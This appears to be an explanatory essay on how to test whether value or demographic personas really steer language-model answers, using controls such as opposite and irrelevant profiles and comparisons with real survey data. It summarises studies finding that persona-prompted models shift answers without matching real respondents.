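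Swapping in the opposite profile shows whether the profile matters. The tester switches "very" and "not very" in Marta's two sentences and changes nothing else. If the yes rate stays near the default of 20%, the profile isn't affecting the answer. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) tests the two poles of each value separately, a sensible choice because the default often lies close to one of them. Here, Marta's profile can lower the yes rate by at most 20 points, while the opposite profile can raise it by up to 80. Averaging the two effects would hide the fact that a profile works in only one direction.

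For free-text answers, the same study forbids the model to quote or restate the viewpoint in its prompt. Otherwise, a judge model might find the right stance in an answer that only repeats the prompt.

Models often pass this control easily. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that an explicit instruction made the requested value the most prominent in all 20 combinations of model and value it tested. The values included power and hedonism, which the models initially disfavoured.

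The irrelevant profile shows how much any extra text would change the answers. Marta's could read "Drinking strong coffee after breakfast is very important to you. Wearing matching socks is not very important to you." It has the same grammar and length (19 words) as her real profile. In the example, it lowers the yes rate from 20% to 8% and the flip rate from 32% to 15%. The real profile lowers the flip rate by 28 points, so 17 of those points don't depend on Marta's values. A tester who compared Marta only with the model's default would have attributed all 28 points to tradition.

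*The Quine Test* (2026), which gives models descriptions of themselves, used a 529-word text about ocean currents as a control. It also tried other unrelated passages, at several lengths and in two styles, in case the mood of a single passage affected the result. *Principled Personas* (2025) scores a model by its worst result across a group of irrelevant personas, such as one that adds only a name to a maths problem. This is stricter than an average, which could hide one bad result. Bang and colleagues included a placebo persona made of hobbies and routines, which matched real opinion less well than their full personas.

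Comparing the persona with real people who fit its profile detects stereotypes. A stereotyped Marta would pass all the other controls, because a stereotyped traditionalist's answers would also change with negation, stakes and values. But Marta's answers alone can't show whether she is a stereotype. If 30% of real people with her values accept the car park, she may belong to the other 70%. The tester therefore needs many personas that share her values but differ in traits such as age and job. If only 3% of their answers accept the car park, the model is exaggerating how often people with these values reject it.

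It also helps to compare personas with a simple baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) predicts each person's answer from demographics alone, using other people's real answers, and scores the models against that prediction. A persona that does no better than this baseline adds nothing to an ordinary table of survey results. *Greener Than Humans?* separates how far a role shifts a model's environmental attitudes from how close the model gets to the known attitudes of five social groups. These need separate scores because a large shift may not bring the model any closer to the group.

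### Moving answers without matching people

The best illustration is *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, July 2026), which asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey across 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt told the model to answer as a person from the country, and another asked it to predict how such a person would answer. A third gave only the user's country, and a fourth gave no country. The study collected 21,008 responses.

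They measured how far each answer shifted from the model's answer in English with no country specified, and how much closer the shift brought it to the real answers. Both measures use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Persona: distance moved | Persona: gain in closeness | Forecast: distance moved | Forecast: gain in closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.019 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
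| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.216 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

With a persona, answers got closer to their target by between 9% and 27% of the distance they moved, out of a possible 100%. Even a good forecaster would score below 100%, because one answer can't match a country whose people disagree. But much of the movement was unhelpful. In Qwen's forecasts for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, about a quarter of the answers improved and about 40% got worse.

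Some of the movement may also be chance, since the total works out to one response per combination of question, country, prompt and model. Changing the language without naming a country moved answers by 0.105 to 0.137, with almost no gain in closeness and sometimes a loss. The country cues helped most with religion and least with trust in institutions and democracy, so testing personas only on questions about God would give a much too optimistic result.

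Demographic personas had even less effect in the February 2026 study *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. It gave two open models up to eight facts about each real American respondent and asked 31 World Values Survey questions. Llama 2 13B matched the person's answer 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one. Qwen3 4B went from 39.1% to 39.8% when the persona was added. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%.

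Some changes were larger than the overall ones. The persona raised Llama's accuracy from 34.7% to 36.6% for people on low incomes, but lowered it from 37.9% to 36.7% for people on medium incomes. Results for a few questions also changed much more than the rest. The study shows that a persona can redistribute errors without reducing them. It can't show that value profiles fail, because both models are weak by current standards and the personas contained no values.

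Profiles that include values have a different problem, because they influence synthetic answers far more than real ones. The November 2026 study *Answering the persona, not the person* built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on one real participant in the European Social Survey. Their profiles contained 21 value ratings as well as country and life circumstances. On 15 attitude questions, the profile accounted for 19% of the variation in people's own answers. In the models' answers, it produced variation equal to 62% of the total human variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The study calls this excess influence over-determination.

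The synthetic answers correlated at only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the person behind the profile. Both correlations were well below the roughly 0.44 (the square root of 0.19) that a perfect prediction of the average answer for each profile would have reached. Asking GPT-5-mini again didn't restore the missing variety, since the variation between its repeated answers was only 12% as large as the human variation that the profile left unexplained.

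A persona can be very steady because the model treats a few values as decisive when real people don't. For most questions, hiding the profile's most influential attribute made the model rely on the next most influential one. The study didn't reword its questions, but such a persona would probably do well on a flip test because of this overweighting.

Simulated answers can also match real ones well overall while making the differences between groups too large or too small. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulated countries differed from one another as a percentage of how much the real ones differ. A result above 100% means the differences are exaggerated (caricature), and one below 100% means they are understated (flattening). Prompts that gave only a country produced 184–501%, while detailed personas produced 14–59%. The detailed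 personas still matched each country's answers best on most of the usual measures.

Those measures barely detect the flattening of differences between countries. When Chae and colleagues moved the real World Values Survey answers 20% of the way towards the international average, 38% of the divergence between countries disappeared, but the resulting error was only 0.5% of the typical error of a simulated sample. Their own measure can also miss errors, because two countries could swap answers and still score 100%. Some of the flattening may also come from the detailed personas, whose attributes they drew without regard to country.

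The Pew Research Center reported related problems in September 2026. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and give some answers almost unanimously. A companion piece, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), reported especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

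A persona-prompted model can match the size of a real group difference without answering like real people. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires using profiles of real Lithuanian employees, then changed one fact in the profile at a time. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real gap of 0.46. But each simulated person used a much narrower part of the answer scale than real people did, and a simple classifier could distinguish every model's sample from the human sample almost perfectly. A statistical model fitted to other employees' answers reproduced the survey's structure as well as the best language model did.

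### How much consistency to want

An assistant that follows a user's values has strong reason to give the same advice however a question is phrased. The user wants advice that fits their priorities, and whether they write "Do you think that" or "In your view" is no evidence of what those priorities are. If the phrasing decides the advice, two people with the same values get different answers because they phrase the question differently. Anyone who words the question for them, such as a company that designs a form, also gains influence over the answer. People ask for advice partly to avoid their own slips, so the fact that they are inconsistent too doesn't excuse an inconsistent assistant.

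The aim is for wording to have no effect on the answer when it carries no information. But a user who writes "mercy killing" may be revealing an attitude, and an assistant that ignored the phrase would be ignoring evidence. An assistant can also be consistent but misleading if it firmly recommends one side under every wording when the user's values conflict almost evenly. It would be better for it to say, under every wording, that the choice is close.

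Simulated respondents, by contrast, should answer as people would, and people react to wording. In Rugg's experiment, replacing "allow" with "forbid" changed opposition by 21 points. A simulated sample that gave the same result for both verbs would be more logically consistent than the public, but it would get at least one of the two polls badly wrong. It also couldn't help researchers choose which verb to use in a questionnaire.

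*Answering the persona, not the person* attributes to Zaller and Feldman (1992) the view that people answer a pollster by averaging the considerations that come to mind, which vary from one occasion to the next, rather than by recalling a finished opinion. If that is right, some inconsistency is part of the opinion, and removing it misrepresents how firmly people hold their views. Bang and colleagues therefore penalised personas during development for being either more or less reliable than people.

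Because noise is easier to add than to remove, researchers could make personas perfectly steady and add human-like noise afterwards to reproduce random changes between answers to identical questions. This wouldn't work for wording effects, because researchers would need to know which wording pushes which people in which direction, and that usually requires asking people.

For the same reason, matching the human flip rate isn't enough. A tester could set the temperature so that personas change sides on repeated questions as often as people do, but they might do so on the wrong questions, and the effects of rewording still wouldn't match. The proper benchmark is a split-ballot experiment with human respondents on the same wordings, and the simulated shift should have the same direction and roughly the same size as the human one.

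| Use | Target | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that follows one user's values | Excess flip rate near zero on equivalent wordings, with clear changes when the stakes change | The user's own considered choices |
| Simulating a poll | Retest rate and wording effects close to people's | Real answers to the same wordings, by group |
| Testing draft wordings | The same shifts as people, question by question | Split-ballot experiments |
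| Comparing broad groups | Group differences that hold up across many wordings | Real differences between those groups |

Some uses don't require a model to imitate a respondent convincingly. If a researcher only wants to know what people in a country probably think, the results of Wedgwood and colleagues favour asking for a forecast instead of role-play, at least with three of their four models. Using a model to help choose survey questions also seems realistic. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before a Baltimore survey began, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The predictions ranked the questions well by average answer (a correlation of 0.71) and by the gap between city and county residents (0.88).

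The simulated answers were worse at predicting which questions would divide respondents most (0.31), and they varied only about 60% as much as real ones. The study compared different questions, not different wordings of one question, so it doesn't show that simulated respondents can choose between "allow" and "forbid".

Persona-prompted models are hardest to defend as stand-ins for particular people. *Answering the persona, not the person* concludes that its results don't support this use, and adding detail to the profile may only make the persona more predictable. A stable digital copy of a customer or voter could therefore give the same wrong answer every time, and a rewording test would not detect the error.
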